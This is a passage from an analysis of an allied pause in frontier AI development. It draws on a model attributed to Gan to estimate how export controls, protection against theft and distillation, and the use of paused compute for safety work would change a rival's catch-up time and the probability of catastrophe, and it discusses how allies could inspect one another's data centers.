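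The allies could gain some extra time without China's consent. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through export controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving what the follower learns from the leader, which would require better protection against theft and distillation, lengthens it to 14.9 months. These measures might make China less willing to join later.

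The allies' actions during the pause would matter as much as its length. If both countries race, Gan's model gives a catastrophe probability of 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader reduces it to 29 percent if the leader moves its research computing to safety work, but only to 71 percent if it uses all its chips to serve customers. The gap between those two results is a serious objection to the simplest way of enforcing a pause, which is to allow only inference for outside customers. A pause law would have to allow safety research too, even though inspectors would then have to distinguish more kinds of work.

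The 29 percent also depends on the optimistic assumption that the follower's AI stops being dangerous once the leader has built a system better than human experts in every field. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it reaches the same level, a pause by the allies alone lowers the probability only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

A pause among allies would be easier to inspect than one that included China, since the members could visit each other's data centers and carry out each other's stop orders. They could use the time to test their inspection methods and show China that they were willing to accept limits. But they would also have to decide when to resume, and China would have no duty to report its progress to them. They could track the models that Chinese companies released, but would have only their intelligence agencies' estimates of the unreleased ones.
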